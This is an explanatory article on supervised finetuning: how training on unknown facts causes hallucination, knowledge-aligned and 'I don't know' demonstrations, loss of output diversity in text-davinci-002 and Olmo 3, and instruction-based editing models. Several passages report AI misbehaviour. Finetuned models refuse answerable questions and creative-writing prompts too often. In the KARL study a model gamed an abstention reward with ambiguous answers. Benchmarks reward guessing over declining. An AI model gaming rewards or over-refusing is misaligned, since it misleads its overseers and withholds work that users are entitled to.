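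To test this, they taught the model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Learning a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million identifiers lowered it by at most 4. When they taught it 10,000 places with names that mixed the two styles, the loss grew steadily as the names became more like real ones, from 2.1 to 10.3 points. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece apparently makes "Greece" a more likely answer for Milan too. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

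Kaplan and colleagues take this as evidence against learned guessing, since the model saw equally many unknown facts in both cases. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a habit of guessing learned on strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" might also fail to carry over to questions about Milan. But interference is the more natural explanation for the loss of known facts, and learned guessing still fits what Kang and colleagues found for unknown facts. Both could easily happen in the same training run.

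If interference is the problem, a developer can change the training without changing the demonstrations. One method, self-distillation, penalizes the model when its output probabilities drift too far from those of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the drop in performance on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. Another method updates only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. It also preserved known facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones.

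Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 15,000 examples from Alpaca's teacher-written data. Ordinary SFT lowered factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak, self-distillation by 1.7 and attention-only training by 0.9. Their win rates on AlpacaEval were 50.5%, 52.3% and 47.2% respectively, so attention-only training was the only method that reduced judged helpfulness.

### Editing demonstrations claim by claim

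Long responses are harder to sort than short answers, because one response can mix known and unknown facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split responses into single claims and tried to bring them into line with the base model's knowledge, which they call knowledge-aligned SFT. They used 3,468 opening prompts and their responses from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations. The responses contained about 64,000 claims. Roughly 62% of the claims required knowledge, and the rest were things like opinions or remarks about the context.

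In the main method, Recall Rewrite, GPT-5 mini writes five questions about each claim that requires knowledge, and the base model answers each question twice. GPT-5 mini then judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. For the base version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3, 79% of the claims counted as known. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the response without the claims that don't count as known. If too little is left to answer the prompt, it writes a refusal instead, which happened in 302 cases.

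The method removes some true statements. One response included the correct figure that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. In all ten answers, the base model gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the rewritten response leaves the figure out. Another user quoted a line from "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles and asked which song it was from. The base model consistently named a U2 song, so the method replaced the correct response with a refusal.

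Becker and colleagues compared this with three other ways of building the training data. FLAME, an earlier method, trains on the base model's own answers to factual prompts. Evidence Rewrite also starts from the base model's answers but keeps only claims that Wikipedia supports. UNIT-cut, another earlier method, edits the original responses and removes claims to which the base model gives a low probability. The finetuned models then described 500 people, and 500 entities of many kinds from a set called WildHalu, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. An automatic fact-checker marked each claim as supported or not:

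| Training data | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: share supported | People: refusals | People: supported claims | People: share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 7,882 | 73.0% | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,842 | 80.1% | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| UNIT-cut | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
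| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Training on the model's own answers didn't help, probably because those answers already contained errors. Recall Rewrite produced the most reliable text, but the resulting model refused to describe half of the people and gave only half as many correct facts. UNIT-cut seems better for most uses because it achieved about half of Recall Rewrite's improvement on each test with almost no loss of correct facts.

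The study's main score for biographies rose from 34.1% to 76.4%, but it counts every refusal as fully correct. Without the 252 refusals, Recall Rewrite averages about 52%. Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage also comes from refusals in the training data. When Becker and colleagues included only 100 of these refusals, the model refused 66 biographies, and the share of supported claims fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut's.

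Another experiment better isolates the effect of unknown claims by using versions of the training data with different shares of known claims. Each version had the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary responses and 302 refusals. When all the claims in the training data were known, 51.8% of the model's claims about people were supported, compared with 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. Making half the claims unknown therefore accounted for nearly all of the drop, though the responses also contained fewer claims in the versions with more unknown ones.

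The model trained only on known claims refused to write 214 biographies, while the one trained on an even mixture refused 13, although both were trained on the same number of refusals. This fits the findings of Kang and colleagues. If ordinary responses also contain unfamiliar facts, finetuning links refusal less strongly to unfamiliar questions.

Later training stages can have a similar effect. The official 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 refused to write 9 biographies after SFT, 200 after DPO and 229 after reinforcement learning, while the share of its claims that were supported rose from 30.7% to 51.8%. Becker and colleagues didn't test whether knowledge-aligned data would still help a model that goes through all these stages.

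### Demonstrating "I don't know"

A developer can use unknown facts to teach a model to say "I don't know", instead of removing them from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues did this by replacing the answers to all unknown training questions with that phrase. The finetuned model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, which means it answered 36% of all the questions correctly and 22% wrongly. The model finetuned on the original answers got 43% right and 57% wrong. The replacement thus avoided about five wrong answers for every right answer lost. That is a good trade for medical questions, but perhaps a poor one when wrong answers do little harm. The replacement also made long training safer, since accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8% after 50 epochs.

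To teach a model when to decline, demonstrations that answer "I don't know" have to be paired with questions unfamiliar to the model. Kang and colleagues trained one model with "I don't know" as the response to unfamiliar questions, and another with the same number of these responses assigned to questions at random. The first model declined more often as questions became less familiar, while the second declined about equally often whether or not it could have answered.

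People can't write demonstrations of saying "I don't know" without testing the model first, because whether that is the right response depends on what the model knows. Copying the demonstrations from another model has the same problem. As Goldberg pointed out, a model trained on ChatGPT's outputs may learn to decline questions it could have answered and to try to answer others it can't.

Even when refusals are placed carefully in the finetuning data, models can learn to refuse too often. Becker and colleagues tested their models on ordinary questions and on versions in which an invented concept replaced one of the nouns. The precision and recall they report imply that the Recall Rewrite model refused 79% of the unanswerable questions and about 47% of the answerable ones, compared with 51% and 24% for the model trained on the original responses. The Recall Rewrite model also refused 30 of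 the 541 prompts in IFEval, mostly requests for creative writing, which needed little factual knowledge.

### Other reasons models invent facts

Models would invent facts even if every demonstration matched their knowledge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that pretraining alone produces errors, even when the training text has none. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the researchers expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

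They argue that these errors survive later training because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examined four leading benchmarks and found that none gives credit for declining to answer.

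Kang and colleagues had already shown in a small experiment that the scoring can determine whether a model guesses. They used reinforcement learning with a reward of +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when "I don't know" also earned −3, but declined to answer them when it earned 0. Under the second rule, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 2p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.6.

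Models can exploit rewards meant to teach them to abstain. In *KARL* (2026), a second language model initially judged whether each response was right, wrong or an abstention. The trained model began giving ambiguous answers, which the judge could count as right if they contained the correct answer and as abstentions if they didn't. *KARL* closed this loophole by using a simple program to check for phrases like "I don't know" before the judge graded the response.

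It is still unclear how much each cause contributes in current models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for answering as causes but don't separate them experimentally. For models that reason at length, *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) still treats the effect of rewards as one of five hypotheses and proposes randomised comparisons to test it.

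Models may also lack fewer facts than they appear to. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that leading models failed to recall 26–34% of the tested facts when answering directly, but only 11–12% when they could reason first. More than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors were failures to recall facts that the model had stored. The models may therefore have already stored some of the facts that Gekhman and colleagues called unknown, or that Becker and colleagues removed. Removing such facts from demonstrations could lose a benefit, since training on half-remembered facts helped PaLM 2-S most.

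## Loss of variety in text-davinci-002 and Olmo 3

Output diversity is how much a model's responses differ when users send it the same prompt repeatedly. It matters for requests that have many right answers, such as a request for a story or a random number. Finetuned models often have much less output diversity than their base models. In 2022, people who noticed this in OpenAI's text-davinci-002 blamed RLHF, but OpenAI had trained that model with supervised finetuning.

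### A favourite random number

OpenAI sold text-davinci-002 as one of its instruction-following InstructGPT models. When users asked it for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured a single number, usually 97, 33 or 42 depending on the wording. The favourite had a probability of roughly 10% to 70%, compared with about 1% if all numbers were equally likely. The older base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

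Its answers to open questions were also repetitive. When asked whether bugs are real, it often wrote that there is no one answer to this question and that it is up to the individual to decide. When experimenters changed a few words in the middle of such an answer and let the model continue, it often ended with nearly the same sentence. However, when the prompt contained only the question, the model began with "Yes" slightly more often (38%) than with this noncommittal wording (36%).

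Raising the temperature didn't restore the variety. When sampling at temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. With text-davinci-002, a temperature of 1.4 changed little and 1.9 soon produced nonsense. For example, if at a temperature of 1 a model gives one token almost all the probability and a thousand nonsensical tokens one in ten million each, the nonsensical tokens together get 1% at 1.4 but 17%, or about one token in six, at 1.9.

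### Rated samples instead of RLHF

As Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains, OpenAI used supervised finetuning for text-davinci-002, on human-written demonstrations and highly scored model samples, and used RLHF only for its successor, text-davinci-003. According to the list of models and training methods that OpenAI published in November 2022, labelers had rated those samples 7 out of 7 for overall quality. Before then, RLHF was the obvious explanation for text-davinci-002's loss of variety, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model on whatever scores best and OpenAI's InstructGPT paper had described RLHF.

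That made it possible to compare the two methods. The usual measure is entropy, which describes how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

When prompted for the result of a die roll, text-davinci-002 gave the number 6 a probability of about 73%. If the other five numbers were equally likely, the entropy was 1.47 bits, compared with 2.58 bits for a fair die. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of outcomes, which is about 2.8 for the model and 6 for a fair die.

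In early 2023, the AI safety company Conjecture tested both models this way and compared them with their base model, code-davinci-002, which OpenAI was then withdrawing. It published the results in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (mode collapse means a severe loss of output diversity). On one of the original random-number prompts, the RLHF model did not settle on 97. Across four prompts, two of which imitated a command line, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the finetuned models.

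Conjecture also retested a story that text-davinci-002 kept ending by having the narrator leave. The older base model davinci ended it the same way in six of ten attempts. But this test used a temperature of 0.3, which reduces variety by itself.

RLHF might preserve variety better than SFT because OpenAI's version of RLHF included a penalty, absent from ordinary SFT, for moving far from the probabilities of the starting model. This limits how much the entropy can change. However, RLHF usually starts from a model that has already had SFT, so the penalty can't bring back variety that SFT has removed. Conjecture later added a counterexample from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which the RLHF version had lower entropy on test questions than the base model.

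### What the entropy of one token misses

A commenter on the Conjecture post objected that the experiment only measured the entropy of the next token. OpenAI had once overtrained a model to write positive text, and its stories all ended at a wedding party. If such a model picked the bride's name from eight equally likely names, that choice would have 3 bits of entropy, even though every story would still end the same way.

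The same commenter had found text-davinci-003's poems far more alike than text-davinci-002's, contrary to what the random numbers suggest. Comparing whole responses by meaning would be a better test. The Conjecture researcher had tried this with an OpenAI tool but gave up because the tool rated similar responses as very different.

The origin of the rated samples is a stronger reason to doubt that SFT caused the loss of variety. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, said the samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, SFT may have copied a lack of variety that RLHF had caused. Conjecture considered this unlikely because text-davinci-003 didn't show the effect, but that model came later and can't have produced the samples.

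Selection by rating can also make a model's outputs less varied, whichever method produced the samples. Suppose a model hedges in half of its answers, and labelers give 7 out of 7 to 40% of the hedged answers but only 10% of the direct ones. If only answers rated 7 are selected, 80% of them are hedged. If a model finetuned on them writes the next round of samples and the labelers keep the same standards, the hedged share of the selected answers rises to 94%. OpenAI didn't publish the samples or say how many it used, so it is unclear whether the human demonstrations contributed to the loss of variety.

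### One answer per prompt

In theory, supervised finetuning doesn't have to reduce diversity. Suppose a hundred people each name a number from 1 to 10, and 30 of them choose 7. The loss over all hundred answers is lowest when the model gives 7 a probability of 0.3. But most training sets contain only one response per prompt. If that response is 7, the loss is lowest when the model gives 7 a probability of 1, and each epoch moves the model closer to that (InstructGPT's SFT model was trained for 16).

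The effect on other prompts depends on whether the model memorises only the one answer or becomes more confident in general. The high confidence of InstructGPT's SFT model on the stereotype test was slight evidence of a general increase.

With enough data, the theory seems to hold in practice. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that some models were less varied than the people they were supposed to represent and others were more varied. In all their experiments, adding finetuning data moved the model's diversity towards that of its target, whether the target was human or synthetic. By contrast, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that SFT narrowed the range of outputs across several models and benchmarks. They attribute this to models neglecting rare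 patterns in the finetuning data and losing some of their earlier knowledge.

These findings are compatible because they are based on different comparisons. A model that perfectly learns a uniform set of responses matches its target, but it also loses variety compared with its base model. The loss of variety therefore depends on how varied the training responses are, and on whether there are enough of them for the model to learn how they vary as well as which answer is most common.

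Users often want a narrow distribution of answers to factual questions. If a model gives a claim an 80% chance of being true, it should answer "probably" every time. Answering "yes" in 80% of conversations and "no" in the other 20% would be more varied but worse. But a narrow distribution doesn't suit users who want story ideas, or researchers who want a model to imitate the range of answers in a survey.

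The commentary *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that developers tolerate the loss of variety because each response usually looks better, and the sameness is noticeable only across many responses. It attributes the loss mainly to preference training but also mentions instruction finetuning.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Outsiders couldn't trace the loss in OpenAI's models because they had no access to the intermediate versions. With Olmo 3 they can, since Ai2 released a model from every training stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters:

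- the base model
- three versions of Think, which reasons at length before answering (after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning)
- three versions of Instruct, which answers directly, from the same stages
- six versions called RL-Zero, for which Ai2 applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The 15 tasks included maths, programming, summaries, stories and contested questions. Each model wrote 16 responses to every prompt. For Think, the researchers compared only the final answers, not the reasoning.

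Their main measure is semantic diversity. A separate program turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow in space. Responses with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Semantic diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity of all pairs of responses. For example, if three stories have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 and the diversity is 0.4.

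This is how much of the base model's semantic diversity was left after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Models | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | 93% |

SFT therefore accounts for nearly all of the loss in Think, where it removed 62% of the diversity. In Instruct, SFT removed 38% and DPO removed a further 23 percentage points. Think and Instruct end up with about the same diversity, so testing only the released models would miss this difference between stages. RL-Zero kept most of its diversity but was much less capable. Its versions solved 50–61% of the GSM8K maths problems, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

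Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT model, not from the base model, so its diversity figure reflects two rounds of SFT. The first round cut diversity to 38% of the base model's level, and the second raised it to 62%.

Karouzos and colleagues think the difference comes from the data. Think learned mostly from two teacher models, while Instruct's training responses came from several sources. The researchers sensibly recommend using more than two teachers when variety matters, but the study didn't include a comparison that changed only the number of teachers. Instruct's teachers included several GPT models from one company, so they may be less varied than their number suggests. Karouzos and colleagues also raise the possibility that retraining a narrow model on almost any different data might have made its responses more varied.

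Teacher outputs make up most of both SFT data sets, so these percentages don't measure the effect of human demonstrations. Responses by many different people would probably be more varied, but some narrowing could remain if each prompt still had only one response.

### Wording, reasoning and temperature

The loss was in meaning, not wording. For stories, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the final Think model, while a measure of distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Base models tend to repeat themselves, which may explain part of that rise. Even so, the result supports the objection to counting single tokens, because a model can use more varied wording than before and still tell much the same story.

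Sampling temperature explains little of the loss. The researchers used 0.6 for every model, although Ai2 recommends 1.0 for the base model. Lowering the base model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reduced its semantic diversity by 11% on average, far less than the 62% that Think lost in SFT.

They also made Think answer without reasoning first, to see if the format of its responses caused the sameness. They report that this did not restore diversity on any task and conclude that the narrowing is in the model's parameters. That is true of most tasks, but on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarise, the final Think model's diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.353. However, a model judge preferred these summaries to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%, so some of the added variety may be mistakes.

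### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

A model can lose variety simply by making fewer mistakes. If a base model gives six different wrong answers to a maths problem and a finetuned model is always right, the finetuned model is less varied and nobody should mind. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity a second time using only the correct responses. These are their results for the base model and the final Instruct model on three tasks. The last column divides the loss among correct responses by the loss among all responses:

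| Task | All responses: base | All responses: Instruct | Correct only: base | Correct only: Instruct | Real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |

Nearly all of the variety lost in programming consisted of programs that didn't work, while most of the variety lost on IFEval came from responses that had followed the instructions. The study's summary figures for the share of lost variety that came from correct responses are a little lower, at 83% for IFEval, 57–64% for maths and under 10% for HumanEval, but the tasks rank in the same order.

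The comparison is rough because it needs at least two correct responses to a prompt. The base model often fails on hard problems, so its correct responses come mostly from easier problems, which may allow less variety.

Real narrowing makes it less useful to sample a model several times and take the most common answer. This method works best when the mistakes differ from each other and the right answer keeps coming up. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points, to 93.4%. Think had little room to improve, but voting also had unequal effects on two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. It added 15 points for the RL-Zero model and 7 points for Think without reasoning, whose correct answers were half as diverse.

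Voting can even reduce accuracy. On TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions, every model was less accurate when its most common answer was used than when it answered only once. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, asking again mostly produces the same mistake.

### Better stories that resemble each other

The trade-off is sharpest in creative writing, where variety is part of what people want. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which applies the idea of entropy to the similarities between responses and expresses the result as a number of different stories. Sixteen identical stories score 1, sixteen completely unrelated ones score 16, and two stories with a similarity of 0.6 score 1.65.

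The base model's 16 stories per prompt had an average variety score of 6.9, compared with about 2.6 for the final versions of Think and Instruct. But when GPT-4.1 mini judged the stories, those from Think and Instruct beat the base model's 97.3% of the time. Most of this improvement in win rate came with SFT, after which the rates were already 96.8% for Think and 93.1% for Instruct. RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety in stories but won only about half of its comparisons with the base model.

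The win rate doesn't measure this loss of variety, because the judge compares one story with another and never sees the remaining fifteen. A user who asks for one bedtime story is probably better off with the finetuned model, but a teacher who gives the same prompt to thirty pupils, each with their own chatbot, will get thirty versions of two or three stories.

People may also judge a text by different criteria than a model does. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had people judge poems by Llama 3.1 models in a small contest. The base models wrote the most original poems in every case, while finetuning seemed to make poems more pleasant but less original. The contest was too small to be conclusive, but it is a reason not to treat a 97% win rate as a complete measure of good writing.

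On contested questions, a model that loses variety may offer only one point of view. Think lost 78% of its semantic diversity on PRISM, a collection of value-laden conversations. Karouzos and colleagues stress that they can't tell which views disappeared, since a model could use similar language for opposing positions or varied language for a single one.

### Random numbers and hiding places

West and Potts also ran a random-number test like the one from 2022, this time with models whose training was public. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model with Meta's finetuned version and with three stages of Tülu 3, which has the same base model. Tülu's SFT data combine human-written responses with many written by other models. They asked each model to pick an integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each.

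All the finetuned models favoured 7. The base model also picked 7 most often but was much closer to an even spread, so finetuning exaggerated an existing preference. Among the finetuned models, the one finetuned only with SFT was the least uneven, and Meta's version, whose training also included DPO, chose 7 most of the time. When the models produced ten numbers in a row, the finetuned ones usually avoided repeats, as people tend to do. Three repetitions are the most common result in truly random sequences of this kind, and the base model's sequences matched that.

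Being predictable matters more in a game. In hide and seek, the model chose a hiding place in each round, and an opponent with access to its probabilities searched the most likely one. A player who hides at random wins about 86% of the time. The results for the models with 70 billion parameters were:

| Model | Rounds won |
|---|---|
| Base model | 75.5% |
| Tülu, SFT only | 53.1% |
| Tülu, SFT and DPO | 34.9% |
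| Tülu, all stages | 33.2% |
| Meta's finetuned version | 31.0% |

The model lost 22 points after SFT and another 18 after DPO. In rock paper scissors, SFT also did less damage than any other training recipe at both model sizes tested. This pattern is closer to Olmo 3's Instruct, where SFT and DPO both removed a good deal of variety, than to Think, where SFT removed almost all of it. Together, the two studies do not support the view that the main cause is always SFT, or that it is always RLHF or DPO.

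### Sameness across different models

If many developers finetune on similar responses, their models may also become more alike. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. Responses from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 71% to 82%, depending on the pair of models. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

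The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the responses fell into two groups, a larger one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and re-examined some of the original data. In the original responses, 90.2% compared time to a river and only 3.3% compared it to weaving, so one idea dominated and the many alternatives were rare. This does not make the models look more original. But responses about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, so time is a poor example of how models usually behave.

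Their more serious objection is to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of repetition and compared it with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two descriptions of an iPhone case will share a topic, a format and many words. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also exceeded 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Neither study collected human answers to the same prompts, so the size of the effect compared with human writing is unknown.

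The cause is also uncertain. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on other models' outputs, but they couldn't check either explanation because most developers keep their data secret. Models trained to imitate ChatGPT in 2023 showed that such copying is possible. *Generative AI mode collapse* makes the same point about models trained on text from ChatGPT but never with RLHF. A model finetuned on another model's outputs can therefore inherit narrowness that came from the other model's preference training. Whether this happened with text-davinci-002 is unresolved.

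### Prompts and a changed loss

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased the measured diversity of responses. This conflicts with the claim by Karouzos and colleagues that users can't solve the problem with changes at sampling time alone, but the only such change they tested in the finetuned models was switching off Think's reasoning. Prompting also relies on users, who may not realise they are getting the same ideas as everyone else.

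Developers can instead change the SFT loss. The loss that Klypa and Cherednichenko propose, called TOFU, addresses both neglected patterns and forgetting, and it increased diversity across several models while keeping the quality of responses high. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, add a term that discourages certainty, but only where a text could reasonably continue in more than one way. For a training token with probability p, the loss is

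−log p + M · (p − ½)²

M is 1 if the combined probability of the model's two or three most likely tokens is fairly low, and 0 otherwise. In a solution to a geometry problem, for instance, the first word of a step could be "Multiply" or "First", so M might be 1. After "5 × 3 =" there is only one good continuation, so M should be 0 and the ordinary loss applies.

The added term is smallest at p = ½, but training still raises the probability above that. At p = 0.9, the slope of the ordinary loss is −1/p, or −1.11, and the added term contributes 2(p − ½), or +0.8. The combined slope is −0.31, which is 28% of its usual size, and it shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. Below ½, the added term pushes in the same direction as the ordinary loss, so the model still learns tokens to which it had assigned low probability.

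Chen and colleagues finetuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion on 20,000 maths examples, then gave both the same reinforcement learning. On competition problems, the overlap in wording between the Llama model's solutions fell from 43.1 to 35.6, where lower means more varied. Compared with the ordinary loss, accuracy was slightly lower after SFT but higher after reinforcement learning, by 2.1 points for Llama and 1.2 points for Qwen, averaged over eight maths tests. Accuracy probably ended up higher because reinforcement learning can only reward a good solution if the model sometimes tries it.

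The gain depends heavily on the settings. For Llama, the best result came from applying the added term to about 30% of tokens. With 20% or 50% of tokens, the advantage over the ordinary loss was less than 0.1 points, and with 80% the result was worse than with the ordinary loss. Both models had already been instruction-finetuned before the experiment, and the tests covered only maths. It is an open question whether the method would preserve a base model's range of stories. That question is harder to answer because no program can check which unusual continuations are good.

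## Editing prose on instruction

A request to correct a paragraph has fewer good answers than a request for a story, because most of the right answer is already in the prompt. The model should copy the paragraph and change only what the instruction covers. Finetuned models can do this much better than base models, but they also tend to make changes that nobody asked for, some of which alter the writer's meaning.

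### What an editing demonstration teaches

Given a paragraph followed by "Fix the grammar", a base model might write another exercise, or repeat the paragraph with all its mistakes, since repetition is common in ordinary text.

An editing demonstration consists of a source text, an instruction and a revised text. *CoEdIT* (Raheja, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the training data for its editing model, also called CoEdIT. The instruction is to fix the grammar of "When I grow up, I start to understand what he said is quite right." The revised sentence changes "grow" to "grew", "start" to "started" and "is" to "was". The other eleven of its fourteen words are copied from the source, so most of the tokens in this demonstration train the model to copy.

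Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *HyperEdit*, argue that ordinary SFT therefore gives corrections too little weight. They add a second loss, which counts only the tokens that differ from the source text:

L = L_SFT + λ · L_diff

Zeng and colleagues set λ, the weight of the second loss, to 1. Suppose a 200-token paragraph needs three corrections, and the model gives each copied token a probability of 0.98 and each corrected token 0.1. The average loss is 0.05 over all 200 tokens but 2.30 over the three corrected tokens, so the corrections dominate the combined loss. Together with a second change to the model, the added loss raised the overlap with reference edits by 9% to 30% over an earlier editing model. Only the ordinary SFT loss penalises changing tokens that should stay the same, so Zeng and colleagues' claim that the added loss also prevents unnecessary changes is doubtful.

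### OpenAI's edits service

In 2022, OpenAI launched a separate editing service, which was free during a public test. Customers sent a text and an instruction to the model text-davinci-edit-001, or to code-davinci-edit-001 for programs, and received a revised text. OpenAI suggested using the service to fix spelling or to change a text's tone or structure. Customers could also send an instruction without a text. In OpenAI's example, the model wrote a poem from one instruction, put it in the first person after the next, and turned it into a letter after a third.

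The service took the source text and the instruction in separate fields. Dunn (2023), a Microsoft engineer who added the service to a text editor, reports in *OpenAI API endpoints* that this separation made the model harder to mislead with instructions hidden in the source text. Dunn also found the model unsuitable for summaries because its output stayed close to the original.

Some early users reported mixed results in the launch thread, OpenAI's *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*. One asked the model to replace miles with kilometres, and it put the kilometres in brackets after the miles. Another asked for a Spanish translation and got the original text back, with a Spanish version of the instruction at the end. That looks like a base model's mistake, since the model continued the text instead of following the instruction.

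OpenAI called these models new versions of GPT-3 and Codex but never published a paper on them or otherwise disclosed how it had trained them. It hasn't said whether they learned from human revisions, if so how many, or whether preference training followed.

OpenAI soon ended the service and told its users to move to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model, by 4 January 2024. Dunn quotes OpenAI as calling the service "an early exploratory API" and saying that feedback on it had helped develop the chat model.

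### CoEdIT and models without editing data

Raheja and colleagues, by contrast, published their data. They gathered about 82,000 pairs of source and revised texts from existing research datasets, covering grammar, simplification, paraphrase, formality, neutral wording and the joining of choppy sentences. People wrote most of the revised texts, though the paraphrases came from machine translation. The researchers wrote several versions of the instruction for each task and put one, chosen at random, before each source text. They then finetuned FLAN-T5, a family of Google models already finetuned to follow instructions on research tasks.

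They compared the result with other models on a range of editing tests. The main measure, SARI, compares an output with both the source text and human revisions, and rewards a model for adding, deleting and keeping the right words. These are some of the overall scores:

| Model | Training after the base model | No examples | Four examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text copied unchanged | | 27.6 | |
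| GPT-3 | none | 27.4 | 38.4 |
| LLaMA 7B | none | 28.2 | not reported |
| Alpaca 7B | SFT on teacher outputs | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | SFT and RLHF | 41.6 | 45.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | SFT and RLHF | 36.9 | 40.1 |
| text-davinci-edit-001 | undisclosed | 41.8 | not reported |
| CoEdIT 3B | SFT on research tasks, then on edits | 51.4 | not reported |

Without examples, the base models did about as well as a program that returns the source text unchanged. According to Raheja and colleagues, they often repeated the source or wrote an unrelated continuation. Four worked examples raised GPT-3's score by 11 points, about three quarters of its gap to text-davinci-003. As with the moon-landing prompt, much of the ability was already in the base model. But text-davinci-003 had a newer base model, so the remaining gap doesn't measure the effect of finetuning alone.

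LLaMA and Alpaca offer a cleaner comparison because they differ only in Alpaca's SFT. Surprisingly, the SFT made almost no difference. The prompt format may explain this, since Raheja and colleagues used the same one for every model and acknowledge that another might have suited some of them better.

Finetuning on edits had a much larger effect. It raised the 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5's score from 28.3 to 64.5 on a grammar test and from 37.9 to 80.5 on joining sentences. The finetuned model, CoEdIT, leads general models mainly on tests that use the same collections as its training data. On tests from other collections, it scored 64.5 for grammar and 42.2 for simplification, roughly level with text-davinci-003, which is about 60 times its size and scored 62.4 and 44.6.

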